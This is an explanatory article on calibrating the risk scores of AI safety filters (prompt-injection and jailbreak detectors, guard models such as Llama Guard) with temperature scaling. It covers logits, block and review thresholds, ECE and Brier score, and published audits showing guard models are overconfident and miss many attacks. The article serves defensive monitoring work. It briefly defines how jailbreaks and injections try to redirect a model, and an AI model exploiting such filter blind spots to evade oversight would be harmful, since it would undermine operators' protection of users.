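# Calibrating a safety filter's risk scores with temperature scaling and choosing its block and review thresholds

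## What does a safety filter's risk score mean?

A safety filter is a classifier that operators place before or after a language model to catch attacks and harmful content. The two most important kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to override the model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that the model processes for a user, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, to make the model do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked. Anything that is not an attack counts as benign.

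Safety filters are built in different ways. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is a small classifier with 86 million parameters that reads up to 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time and labels them "benign" or "malicious". Guard models such as Llama Guard are full language models, fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes their use on the user's input before it reaches the main model and on the model's response before it reaches the user. A probe needs the least extra computation, because it is a linear classifier that reuses internal activations the main model has already computed.

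The system around the filter can allow an input, send it to review, or block it. Review can be automated. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a system in which a lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second stage. A flag at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation but does not by itself cause a refusal.

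A probability of attack is the probability that an input counts as an attack under a particular labelling rule. Meta, for example, counts a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, even if the request is harmless or the attempt would fail. Under that rule, a plain request for help with a crime is benign. Two filters with different rules can therefore give the same input different scores that are both correct.

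### From logit to score

The last step of the filter's computation yields an unbounded number z, the logit. In a probe it is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. The higher the logit, the more the input resembles the attacks in the training data. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is the risk score p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The inverse function is z = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to a logit of about 0.85. Adding 1 to any logit multiplies the odds by e, or roughly 2.7. Scores near 0 or 1 can be misleading because large changes in the odds barely change them. Moving from z = 4 to z = 8 raises the odds from about 55:1 to almost 3,000:1, but the score rises only from 0.982 to 0.9997, which a dashboard with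 two decimals would show as 0.98 and 1.00.

Many filters produce two logits, one for each class, and convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates both and divides each result by the sum of the two. With two classes, this is the same as taking the sigmoid of the difference between the logits, so the difference serves as the single logit. Dividing the top and bottom of e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)) by e^(z_unsafe) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_unsafe − z_safe))), which is the sigmoid of z_unsafe − z_safe. If "unsafe" has a logit of 5.1 and "safe" has one of 3.1, the score is the sigmoid of 2, or 0.88.

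Guard models need an extra step because a language model spreads its predictions over its whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues describe the usual practice, which is to apply the softmax only to the logits of the label words. Some developers adjust the formula further. The image filter in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) divides the log-likelihoods of "Yes" and "No" by a temperature and uses a second constant to pull the result towards one half.

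### When is a score a probability?

A sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so falling in that range doesn't make p a probability. p can be read as a probability only if it matches observed frequencies, which has to be tested on data. This property is called calibration. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

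Their definition concerns confidence in whichever class the model predicts. For a filter the two-class version that Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) use in *Calibration of Neural Networks* is more to the point, since it compares the score for the positive class with the share of positives. Of the inputs scored p, a fraction p should be attacks, for every value of p:

P(attack | score = p) = p

A filter can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Suppose it gives half its inputs a score of 0.9, of which 80% are attacks, and the other half a score of 0.1, of which none are. A score of 0.1 means a confidence of 0.9 that the input is benign, so every prediction has a confidence of 0.9. Overall, 90% of the predictions are right, so the filter is perfectly calibrated by the first definition. It fails the second because the attack rates at the two scores are 80% and zero, not 90% and 10%.

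Training does not guarantee that a filter's scores are calibrated. Classifiers usually learn by minimising log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Guo and colleagues recall the textbook result that, in expectation, log loss is lowest exactly when the model reproduces the true probabilities. But a real training set is finite, and a large network can learn to classify nearly all of it correctly. After that, the loss can still fall if the logits grow larger in magnitude. An attack with a logit of 2 contributes a loss of 0.127, one with a logit of 4 contributes 0.018, and one with a logit of 8 contributes about 0.0003. Training therefore keeps increasing the filter's confidence long after there are no more mistakes to correct. The filter still makes mistakes on new inputs, and it now gives those inputs extreme scores.

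Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% but its log loss rose, so the network became more accurate while its probabilities got worse. They did not claim to have established the cause, and they studied image and document classifiers from a decade ago. But the pattern also appears in guard models. For several of those that Liu and colleagues examined, most predictions had a confidence above 90%, and confidence exceeded accuracy.

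A second reason is that developers commonly train filters on data with a far higher share of attacks than real traffic. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained their guard model on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe. They note that the sigmoid of its score equals the probability of "unsafe" only if safe and unsafe examples are equally common.

How much that condition matters depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. The running example here is an imaginary chat service that receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, so the base rate is 0.1%. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half attacks and half benign requests. Among test requests that score 0.9, there are nine attacks for every benign request. In the service, benign requests are 999 times as common as attacks, so the odds of 9 to 1 become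 9 to 999, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of just under 1% that the request is an attack. This assumes that the service receives the same kinds of attacks and benign requests as the test set contains, only in different proportions.

### Calibration against discrimination

Calibration is also separate from discrimination, which is how well the scores rank attacks above benign inputs, regardless of the scores' actual values. Most evaluations of filters report discrimination, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn benign input, with ties counting half.

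Two toy filters on the example service show that a filter can have one property without the other. The first gives each of the 100 attacks a score of 0.30 and each of the 99,900 benign requests a score of 0.20. Its AUROC is 1, the maximum, and a cut-off at 0.25 separates attacks from benign requests without error. But the scores are badly wrong as probabilities, because every request scored 0.30 is an attack and every request scored 0.20 is benign. An operator who trusted them and blocked at 0.5 would let all 100 attacks through.

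The other toy filter gives every request a score of 0.001. Exactly 0.1% of requests are attacks, so the filter is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless, with an AUROC of 0.5, because any threshold blocks either every request or none.

Real filters fall between these extremes, usually nearer to the first. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) explains that, in practice, a detector with badly calibrated scores may rank attacks correctly on average and still score many of them below the threshold at which the system acts.

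### The four outcome counts

That line is the threshold, a cut-off on the score at which the action changes. With one threshold and two kinds of input there are four possible outcomes, and every error rate of a filter comes from counting them. Suppose the example service blocks at a score of 0.7 or above, and one day's traffic turns out as follows (the counts are invented, but not unusual for a decent filter):

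| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the filter flags (999 out of 99,900, or 1%). The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of attacks that it lets through (10 out of 100, or 10%). Many papers instead report the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 90%, and call it recall or the true-positive rate. Raising the threshold never increases the false-positive rate and never decreases the miss rate.

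Each of these two rates is calculated within a single class, so neither depends on the base rate. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, relies on this property. The share of blocked requests that are attacks does depend on the base rate. Here only 90 of the 1,089 blocked requests are attacks, about 8%, so the filter blocks about eleven legitimate requests for each attack it stops. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, the same filter and threshold would produce ninety correct blocks for every false one. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that even modest false-positive rates become a serious problem when most inputs are benign.

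They also warn that a high AUROC can hide a poor miss rate at the thresholds that matter, and Meta's own figures show this. On a private benchmark, the first version of Prompt Guard reached an AUROC of 0.987 on English prompts and the second reached 0.998. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the first version caught only 21.2% of the attacks, while the second caught 97.5%. If those rates held in the example service, the first version would miss 79 attacks a day and the second two or three, with 999 false alarms either way. AUROC can hide such a gap because it averages the catch rate over all false-positive rates, including ones that no service would tolerate.

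### What a cut-off of 0.7 commits an operator to

Some filters produce a score that is not meant as a probability of attack. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores severity from 0 to 100 and suggests cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. A score of 70 is a judgement of how bad the content is, and the filter may be quite certain of it. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability that a response the model has only begun to write will turn out unsafe, rather than the probability of an attack. It estimates this by letting the model finish the response 16 times and counting how many of the versions a judge model marks as unsafe.

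Commercial services can be vaguer about what their scores mean. In the guide to its moderation service, OpenAI describes the category scores as the model's "confidence", on a scale from 0 to 1, and advises developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* reproduces an earlier version of the documentation, which also said that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide omits that warning but doesn't claim that the scores are calibrated.

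An operator can use such scores without calibrating them. Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds by running benign prompts through the detector and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. This may be enough for a service that only wants to limit false alarms, as long as its traffic resembles those prompts. But the threshold is a position in one filter's ranking, so it does not transfer to another filter, and perhaps not to the next version of the same one. OpenAI warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the underlying model. The threshold also doesn't give the probability that a request with that score is an attack, which an operator needs to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss.

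If the scores are calibrated, a request that scores exactly 0.7 has a 70% chance of being an attack, and requests with higher scores have a higher chance. At least 70% of the requests blocked at a cut-off of 0.7 should therefore be attacks. The day's counts in the table are far from this. The filter blocked 1,089 requests, so more than 760 should have been attacks, but the service received only 100. With 100 attacks a day, a calibrated filter that blocks at 0.7 could block at most about 142 requests on an average day, however well or badly it ranks them.

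## How does temperature scaling turn scores into probabilities?

Temperature scaling corrects scores that lie too close to 0 and 1, or too close to 0.5. It divides every logit z by the same positive number, the temperature T, before applying the sigmoid:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The result, q, is the corrected score. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves every score away from 0.5. At T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, so the score falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The raw odds of an attack are e^z and the corrected odds are e^(z/T), so the method raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 2 it takes their square root, so odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to 10.

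### The procedure

Whoever runs the filter can find T in five steps:

1. Freeze the filter, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on a calibration set, a collection of labelled inputs kept out of training, and record each input's logit z and its label y (1 for an attack, 0 for a benign input).
3. Pick a trial value of T, replace sigmoid(z) with sigmoid(z/T), and compute the log loss over the whole set.
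4. Repeat with other values until the log loss is as low as it will go.
5. Freeze T as well, and divide every later logit by it.

The calibration set must be separate from the training data. Vasilev and D'yakonov explain that a model's outputs on examples it trained on follow a different distribution from its outputs on new ones. A filter that has almost memorised its training set makes hardly any mistakes there, so its extreme scores would look justified. Developers may calibrate on the held-out data they used to tune their training settings. Guo and colleagues also allow this, but they assume that those data and the later inputs come from the same distribution. That is a strong assumption for a safety filter, since attackers choose what they send.

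Temperature scaling uses log loss to correct a fault that arose from minimising log loss, an apparent paradox that Mattei and Loureiro (2026) discuss in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, a study of the method's mathematical properties. A large network has enough parameters to overfit its training set, whereas a single parameter fitted on fresh data is unlikely to overfit. As the calibration set grows, the fitted model also approaches the one closest to the true probabilities among all those a temperature can produce. That model may still be poor if a temperature cannot correct the kind of errors the filter makes.

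With more than two classes, the same T divides every logit inside the softmax:

q_k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

For a guard model with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", dividing both logits by T gives the same probabilities as the sigmoid version, because it also divides their difference by T.

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the temperature setting that makes a language model's text more or less random. A user or developer chooses that setting by hand, whereas calibration fits T to labelled data and uses it to adjust the filter's risk scores, not to generate text.

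### The fitting condition

The mathematics is simpler in terms of b = 1/T, the inverse temperature. The log loss on one input is −ln(sigmoid(bz)) if the input is an attack and −ln(1 − sigmoid(bz)) if it is benign. A single expression covers both cases:

loss = ln(1 + e^(bz)) − y·b·z

Its derivative with respect to b is z·(sigmoid(bz) − y). At the lowest point of the total loss these derivatives add up to zero, so the fitted b satisfies

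Σ z·(sigmoid(bz) − y) = 0

where the sum runs over the calibration set. The bracket is the error of the corrected score on one input, and the logit in front is its weight. Inputs with extreme logits therefore dominate the fit, while an input with a logit of zero has no influence at all. The condition does not require the average score to equal the share of attacks in the calibration set. A fit that also adds a constant to every logit, known as Platt scaling, does guarantee that.

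Mattei and Loureiro state the condition in terms of entropy. If the corrected scores were exactly right, the average log loss would equal the average entropy of the scores, where a score q has entropy −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q). The fitted temperature is the one at which the observed loss equals this average entropy. If the observed loss is higher, the filter is overconfident and T has to rise.

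The total loss is convex in b, so any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum. This is because the second derivative of each input's loss is z²·sigmoid(bz)·(1 − sigmoid(bz)), which is never negative. If at least one logit is nonzero, the slope of the total loss always increases with b, so it can equal zero at no more than one value of b.

Almost any numerical method will find that crossing. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten iterations of a standard solver, which took a fraction of a second. Bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval where the slope changes sign, also works. The Python library scikit-learn includes temperature scaling with a solver. To keep T positive without an explicit constraint, *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) writes it as e^τ and searches over τ, which can be any real number.

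The fit fails if the filter makes no mistakes on the calibration set, meaning that every attack has a positive logit and every benign input has a negative one. Then z(sigmoid(bz) − 1) is negative for every attack, and z·sigmoid(bz) is negative for every benign input. Since every term in the sum is negative for every b, the loss keeps falling as b grows, and no finite b minimises it. T approaches zero, and every score approaches 0 or 1.

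That answer would be right for a filter that never errs. Mattei and Loureiro consider it more realistic that the calibration set was too small to contain a mistake, in which case the procedure makes an overconfident filter more overconfident. They describe two remedies. The first requires b ≤ 1, or equivalently T ≥ 1, so that the correction can never make a score more extreme. The second adds light regularisation, such as Laplace smoothing, which in effect treats the labels as slightly uncertain. This matters for safety filters because a developer who calibrates on familiar public attacks may well see no errors.

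The opposite failure occurs when the benign inputs' logits add up to at least as much as the attacks' logits. The slope of the total loss at b = 0 is half the amount by which the benign sum exceeds the attack sum, so here it is zero or positive. No positive b then improves on b = 0, so T grows without limit and every score approaches 0.5. A filter that gives high logits to nearly everything could fail this way on a mostly benign calibration set.

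### A worked example

Suppose a calibration set has 20 inputs. Ten have a logit of +4, and eight of those are attacks. The other ten have a logit of −4, and two of those are attacks. The first group's raw score is 0.982 but its attack rate is 80%, and the second group's raw score is 0.018 but its attack rate is 20%, so the filter is overconfident in both directions.

In the upper group the fitting condition adds up to 4·(10·sigmoid(4b) − 8). In the lower group it is −4·(10·sigmoid(−4b) − 2), which comes to the same amount because sigmoid(−4b) = 1 − sigmoid(4b). The total is zero only if sigmoid(4b) = 0.8. Odds of 0.8 to 0.2 are 4 to 1, so 4b = ln 4, and

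T = 1/b = 4 / ln 4 ≈ 2.89

The corrected scores are exactly 0.8 and 0.2. Other temperatures do worse:

| Temperature | Score at logit +4 | Score at logit −4 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.60 |
| 1 (raw) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 2.89 (fitted) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The four mistakes account for nearly all of the raw loss. Each adds about 4.02 to the total, while each of the 16 correct scores adds 0.018. If the raw scores had been calibrated, the average loss would have been 0.09. After the correction, each mistake adds 1.61 and each correct score adds 0.22. The average is then 0.50, which equals the entropy of a score of 0.8, as the second form of the fitting condition requires.

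The fitted temperature also applies to logits missing from the calibration set. At T = 4 / ln 4, the corrected odds double for every 2 units of logit. A logit of 2 gives odds of 2 to 1 and a score of 0.67 (raw 0.88), while a logit of 6 gives odds of 8 to 1 and a score of 0.89 (raw 0.998). No data support these two scores. They follow from the formula and are right only if the filter's overconfidence has the same form at every logit.

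One temperature fits both groups perfectly here because their attack rates are equally far above and below 50%. Twenty inputs are far too few for real use. If the true attack rate in the upper group were 60%, ten inputs from that group would still include eight or more attacks about one time in six.

Instead of minimizing log loss, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the T at which average confidence in the predicted class equals accuracy. In the worked example, the filter is right on 16 of 20 inputs, so average confidence has to be 0.8, and this method gives the same T as log loss, 2.89. On eight image classifiers, the temperatures from the two methods never differed by more than 0.14. Log loss gave temperatures from 1.07 to 2.14, so all eight networks were overconfident to some degree. The choice of method hardly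 mattered on real data, though Clarté and colleagues' criterion was clearly better on some artificial problems they constructed.

### What a temperature cannot change

Temperature scaling doesn't change how inputs are ranked. Dividing two logits by the same positive T leaves the higher one higher, and because the sigmoid is an increasing function, the input with the higher logit still gets the higher score. Tied inputs stay tied. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it is also the same at every temperature.

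Temperature scaling also leaves decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 unchanged. A score is at least 0.5 exactly when its logit z is at least zero, and dividing z by a positive T doesn't change its sign. The toy filter that scored every attack 0.30 would still miss all of them at this cut-off at any temperature.

A temperature therefore cannot make a filter better at telling attacks from benign inputs. Log loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which comes from the filter's failure to separate the classes. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, points out that no adjustment of finished scores can lower refinement error. An adjustment that keeps distinct scores distinct, as temperature scaling does, leaves it unchanged, so any improvement in log loss over the whole population must come from better calibration, as *Evaluating and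 Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes. In the worked example, calibration error made up 0.32 of the raw loss of 0.82, and fitting the temperature removed all of it. The other 0.50 is refinement error, which only a better filter could reduce.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling still keeps each input's most probable class, so accuracy stays the same, but it can change how inputs rank by the probability of one class. Suppose a filter distinguishes jailbreaks, prompt injections and benign inputs. Input A has logits of 5, 4 and −5 for those classes, and input B has 5, 3 and 3. At T = 1 the probability of a jailbreak is 0.73 for A and 0.79 for B. At T = 4 it is 0.54 for A and 0.45 for B, which reverses the order. To preserve the ranking, an operator can add up the probabilities of the attack classes, convert the sum to a single logit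 and scale that logit.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction to the logits that never changes a predicted class. In the two-class case, a linear correction replaces the logit z with az + c. An input with z = 0 lies on the boundary between the classes and has to stay there, so c must be zero. Positive logits have to remain positive, so a must be positive. The correction is therefore division by a temperature T = 1/a. A more flexible correction must either be nonlinear or change some decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Changing those decisions may not matter for a safety filter, because its operator has little reason to treat 0.5 as special.

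They also show that raising T increases the entropy of the prediction for every input, along with most other reasonable measures of uncertainty. A second result is that temperature scaling produces the prediction closest to the original among all those with the same entropy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. These results are almost trivial with only two classes, because uncertainty can rise only if the score moves towards 0.5. They are more informative for filters that sort inputs into many categories of harm.

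The guarantee about uncertainty applies to each prediction separately, and Mattei and Loureiro warn that changing the temperature can have unexpected effects on the average predicted share of each class. If a filter gives 1,000 benign requests a logit of −6 each, their raw scores add up to 2.5, so the filter in effect predicts two or three attacks among them. At the temperature from the worked example, each score becomes 1/9 and the predicted number of attacks rises to 111. That temperature was fitted on a calibration set in which half the inputs were attacks, so it does not suit traffic that is almost entirely benign.

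### What happens to fixed cut-offs

Any cut-off other than 0.5 means something different after scaling. Suppose the operator in the worked example blocks at 0.9. With raw scores, the filter blocks the ten inputs in the upper group, which are eight of the ten attacks and two of the ten benign inputs. The scaled scores are more accurate, but the highest is 0.8, so if the operator leaves the cut-off at 0.9, the filter blocks nothing and the miss rate rises from 20% to 100%.

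To avoid this, the operator has to convert the cut-off. An input passes a calibrated cut-off t if sigmoid(z/T) ≥ t, which is the same as z/T ≥ logit(t), where logit(t) = ln(t / (1 − t)). Multiplying by T gives z ≥ T·logit(t), and applying the sigmoid to both sides gives the equivalent cut-off on the raw score:

raw cut-off = sigmoid(T·logit(t))

At the temperature from the worked example the conversion gives these values:

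| Calibrated cut-off | Cut-off on the logit | Cut-off on the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.00 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | −2.44 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.44 | 0.920 |
| 0.9 | 6.34 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 13.26 | 0.999998 |

An operator who wants to block inputs with at least a 70% chance of being attacks can therefore either scale the scores and block at 0.7 or leave them alone and block at 0.92. Both rules block the same inputs, so any combination of false alarms and misses that is possible with temperature scaling is also possible by moving the cut-off on the raw scores. Scaling is still useful because it lets the operator choose the cut-off by the probability it represents. The same conversion applies to each edge of an uncertain band.

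An operator can add temperature scaling without changing any decisions by replacing each raw cut-off r with sigmoid(logit(r)/T). In the worked example, a raw cut-off of 0.7 becomes 0.57, which means the filter was already blocking inputs with a calibrated probability of 57% or higher.

The raw cut-off in the last row of the table, 0.999998, is useless if scores are stored in half precision. The largest number below 1 in this 16-bit format is about 0.9995, so no score can fall between that and 1. Comparing the logit with 13.26 avoids the problem.

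### Where the method came from

Two-parameter versions of temperature scaling are older than its name. In 1999 John Platt fitted a logistic curve with a slope and an intercept to the outputs of support vector machines, classifiers that measure an input's distance from a boundary instead of giving a probability. In 2017 Guo and colleagues dropped the intercept, extended the slope to many classes and named the result temperature scaling. They knew of no earlier use in calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace one to the statistician David Cox, who fitted the same single parameter in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. A value of 1 meant that the probabilities passed the test, and a value between 0 and 1 meant, in his words, that they "vary too much".

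The 2017 paper made the method popular because it also explained why modern networks needed the correction. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Guo and colleagues also found that the best temperature for one image classifier kept rising during training, which fits their overfitting explanation.

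Later theory complicates that account. Clarté and colleagues cite work showing that even simple regression models with few parameters relative to their data can be overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro add that in some models the trend in calibration reverses as the number of parameters grows. Temperature scaling corrects overly extreme scores regardless of what caused them.

In the best-known result, Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network that sorts images into 100 classes. They measured its expected calibration error (ECE), here the average gap between confidence and accuracy over 15 bins of confidence. Scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and the log loss from 1.50 to 1.04, while the error rate stayed at 27.83%. A network that labels film reviews as positive or negative is closer to a safety filter because it has only two classes. Its ECE fell from 6.63%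 to 1.84%, again with no change in the error rate. The method did not help a classifier of Reuters news articles, which was already well calibrated. Its ECE went from 0.85% to 0.91%.

In all of these tests, the calibration and test data came from the same source, and no adversary was involved. The tests show how much of a network's overconfidence a single number can remove when nothing else changes.

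### When the logit is not available

Many commercial filters return only a probability p. With two classes nothing is lost, because logit(p) recovers z. Written directly in terms of the probability, the correction is

q = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With more than two classes, the logarithms of the probabilities can replace the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that the result is identical, because the two differ by a constant that is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. Berta and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and found that fitting on log-probabilities was never significantly worse than fitting on logits.

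Rounding is a greater danger. A service that rounds to two decimals reports 0.99 for any score from 0.985 to 0.995, which covers logits from 4.2 to 5.3. A reported score of 1.00 corresponds to an infinite logit, which no temperature can reduce. If even one benign input in the calibration set has that score, the log loss is infinite at every T and the fit fails. An operator can replace 1.00 with a value that would round to it, such as 0.9975, and treat 0.00 the same way, but the fitted temperature will then depend somewhat on the value chosen.

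Some operators use a general-purpose language model as the filter and ask it to state a probability, such as "0.9". *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) examines how to calibrate these numbers and warns against putting them into the softmax as though they were logits. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the softmax turns even a stated certainty of 1 against 0 into 0.73 against 0.27. In one test on film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident, which calls for a temperature above 1. Fitting the temperature this way instead gave 0.31, because it first had to undo the flattening caused by the softmax.

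The remedy is to take logarithms first and then scale. Wang and colleagues tried this with three models that are now several generations old, asking each for a probability that a film review was positive and one that it was negative:

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.12 | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.64 | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.39 | 3.4% | 1.8% |

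The second model needed a temperature below 1 because its probabilities were underconfident. Requiring T ≥ 1 to guard against unreliable fits on small calibration sets would have prevented the correction that helped most in this test.

Stated probabilities have other weaknesses that scaling cannot repair. Mixtral's two numbers added up to 1 for only about three reviews in four, although the softmax step makes the corrected values do so. Without more specific instructions, the models mostly used eleven values (0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0), so many inputs shared the same score. Temperature scaling keeps ties, so no threshold could separate those inputs. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for two decimals, the scores spread out and allowed a finer choice of thresholds. ECE after scaling was slightly worse, at 1.8% instead of 1.0%, but the largest gap in any bin shrank from 52.5%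 to 10.2%. The finer scale is probably worth the slightly higher ECE for a filter whose operator has to set a threshold.

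## How well calibrated are safety filters, before and after scaling?

To measure calibration, an evaluator groups many labelled inputs by score and compares the scores in each group with the fraction of inputs that are attacks. This requires many inputs because a single input either is an attack or is not, so it doesn't provide a frequency to compare with its score. The result depends on the choice of groups and the mix of inputs in the test set, so published figures for safety filters are hard to compare.

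### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram groups scores into bins and plots one point per bin. The horizontal position is the bin's mean score, and the vertical position is the share of the bin's inputs that are attacks. A calibrated filter's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident filter's points lie below the diagonal at high scores and above it at low ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

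ECE = Σ (n_m/N)·|f_m − s_m|

Here n_m is the number of inputs in bin m, N is the total, f_m is the share of attacks in the bin and s_m is its mean score. Suppose a filter produces only four different scores on a test set of 100 inputs:

| Score | Inputs | Attacks | Attack rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 5 points |
| 0.40 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 10 points |
| 0.60 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 10 points |
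| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |

With three bins of equal width, the scores of 0.40 and 0.60 fall into the same bin. That bin's mean score is 0.50 and its attack rate is 50%, so its gap is zero. The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 15, or 8%.

The middle bin looks perfect only because one of its scores is too high and the other too low. With ten bins, the two scores fall in separate bins and ECE is 10%. With two bins it is 6%, and with one bin it is 4%. Splitting a bin never lowers ECE, but very small bins inflate it. Their attack rates differ from their mean scores by chance, and ECE counts the difference as error. For example, if a bin holds ten inputs that each have a score of 0.8 and a true attack probability of 0.8, the gap between its attack rate and mean score still averages almost 10 percentage points.

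Most papers on guard models use the confidence version of ECE, which compares confidence in the predicted class with accuracy. With two classes, that confidence is never below 0.5, so the left half of the diagram is empty. Huang and colleagues instead bin the risk score itself, using ten equal bins. In the example, both versions give an ECE of 10% with ten bins.

The risk-score and confidence versions of ECE diverge when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the test set contains ten times as many benign inputs, with the same distribution of scores among them. The filter has not changed, but only 29% of the inputs that score 0.95 are now attacks, and the ECE of the risk score rises from 10% to 22%. The confidence version rises only to 12%. Scores of 0.05 and 0.95 both have a confidence of 0.95, so they fall in the same bin, where the many correct "benign" verdicts largely hide the false alarms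 at high scores.

A test set with only one class is the extreme case. If every input is an attack, only a score of 1 is perfectly calibrated, and the ECE of the risk score is 1 minus the mean score.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score p and the label y:

Brier score = (1/N)·Σ (p − y)²

A filter that gives every input 0.5 gets 0.25, and lower is better. If the filter produces only a limited number of different scores, the total splits exactly into two parts:

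Brier score = Σ (n_m/N)·(s_m − f_m)² + Σ (n_m/N)·f_m·(1 − f_m)

The first sum is calibration error. The second is refinement error, which measures discrimination and is the error that would remain if each score equalled its group's attack rate. In the example with the original 100 inputs, calibration error is 0.012 and refinement error is 0.142, for a total of 0.154. A filter that gave all 100 inputs a score of 0.46, the overall share of attacks, would have no calibration error but a refinement error of 0.248.

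More than nine-tenths of the example's Brier score therefore has nothing to do with calibration. A guard model can get a better Brier score or log loss than another just by being a better classifier.

Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. An attack that scores 0.001 adds almost 1 to the Brier sum and 6.9 to the log loss. If the score drops to 0.000001, the Brier penalty hardly changes but the log loss penalty doubles to 13.8.

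Fitting a temperature to the example gives T = 1.66. The four scores become 0.15, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.85, and the ECE with ten bins falls from 10% to 6.8%. The calibration part of the Brier score halves to 0.006, while the discrimination part stays at 0.142. All of the improvement comes from the two outer groups. Scaling makes the scores of the two middle groups worse because the filter was already underconfident about them.

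### The first broad audit of guard models

In work presented at a 2025 conference, which later papers start from, Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. They used the confidence version of ECE with 15 bins. The models were three generations of Llama Guard, two versions of Aegis-Guard, WildGuard, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project. All nine can judge responses, and six can also judge prompts.

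None of the filters tested was well calibrated. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the first Llama Guard) on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% (one of the HarmBench classifiers) on responses. Calibration could also vary widely between datasets for the same model. WildGuard had an ECE of 5.0% on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming wording, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

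All of the nine models except MD-Judge and the two Aegis-Guards tended to be overconfident. Liu and colleagues' error rates for the Llama Guard family show that most of its confident mistakes were "safe" verdicts. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of the benign prompts and missed 50% of the toxic ones.

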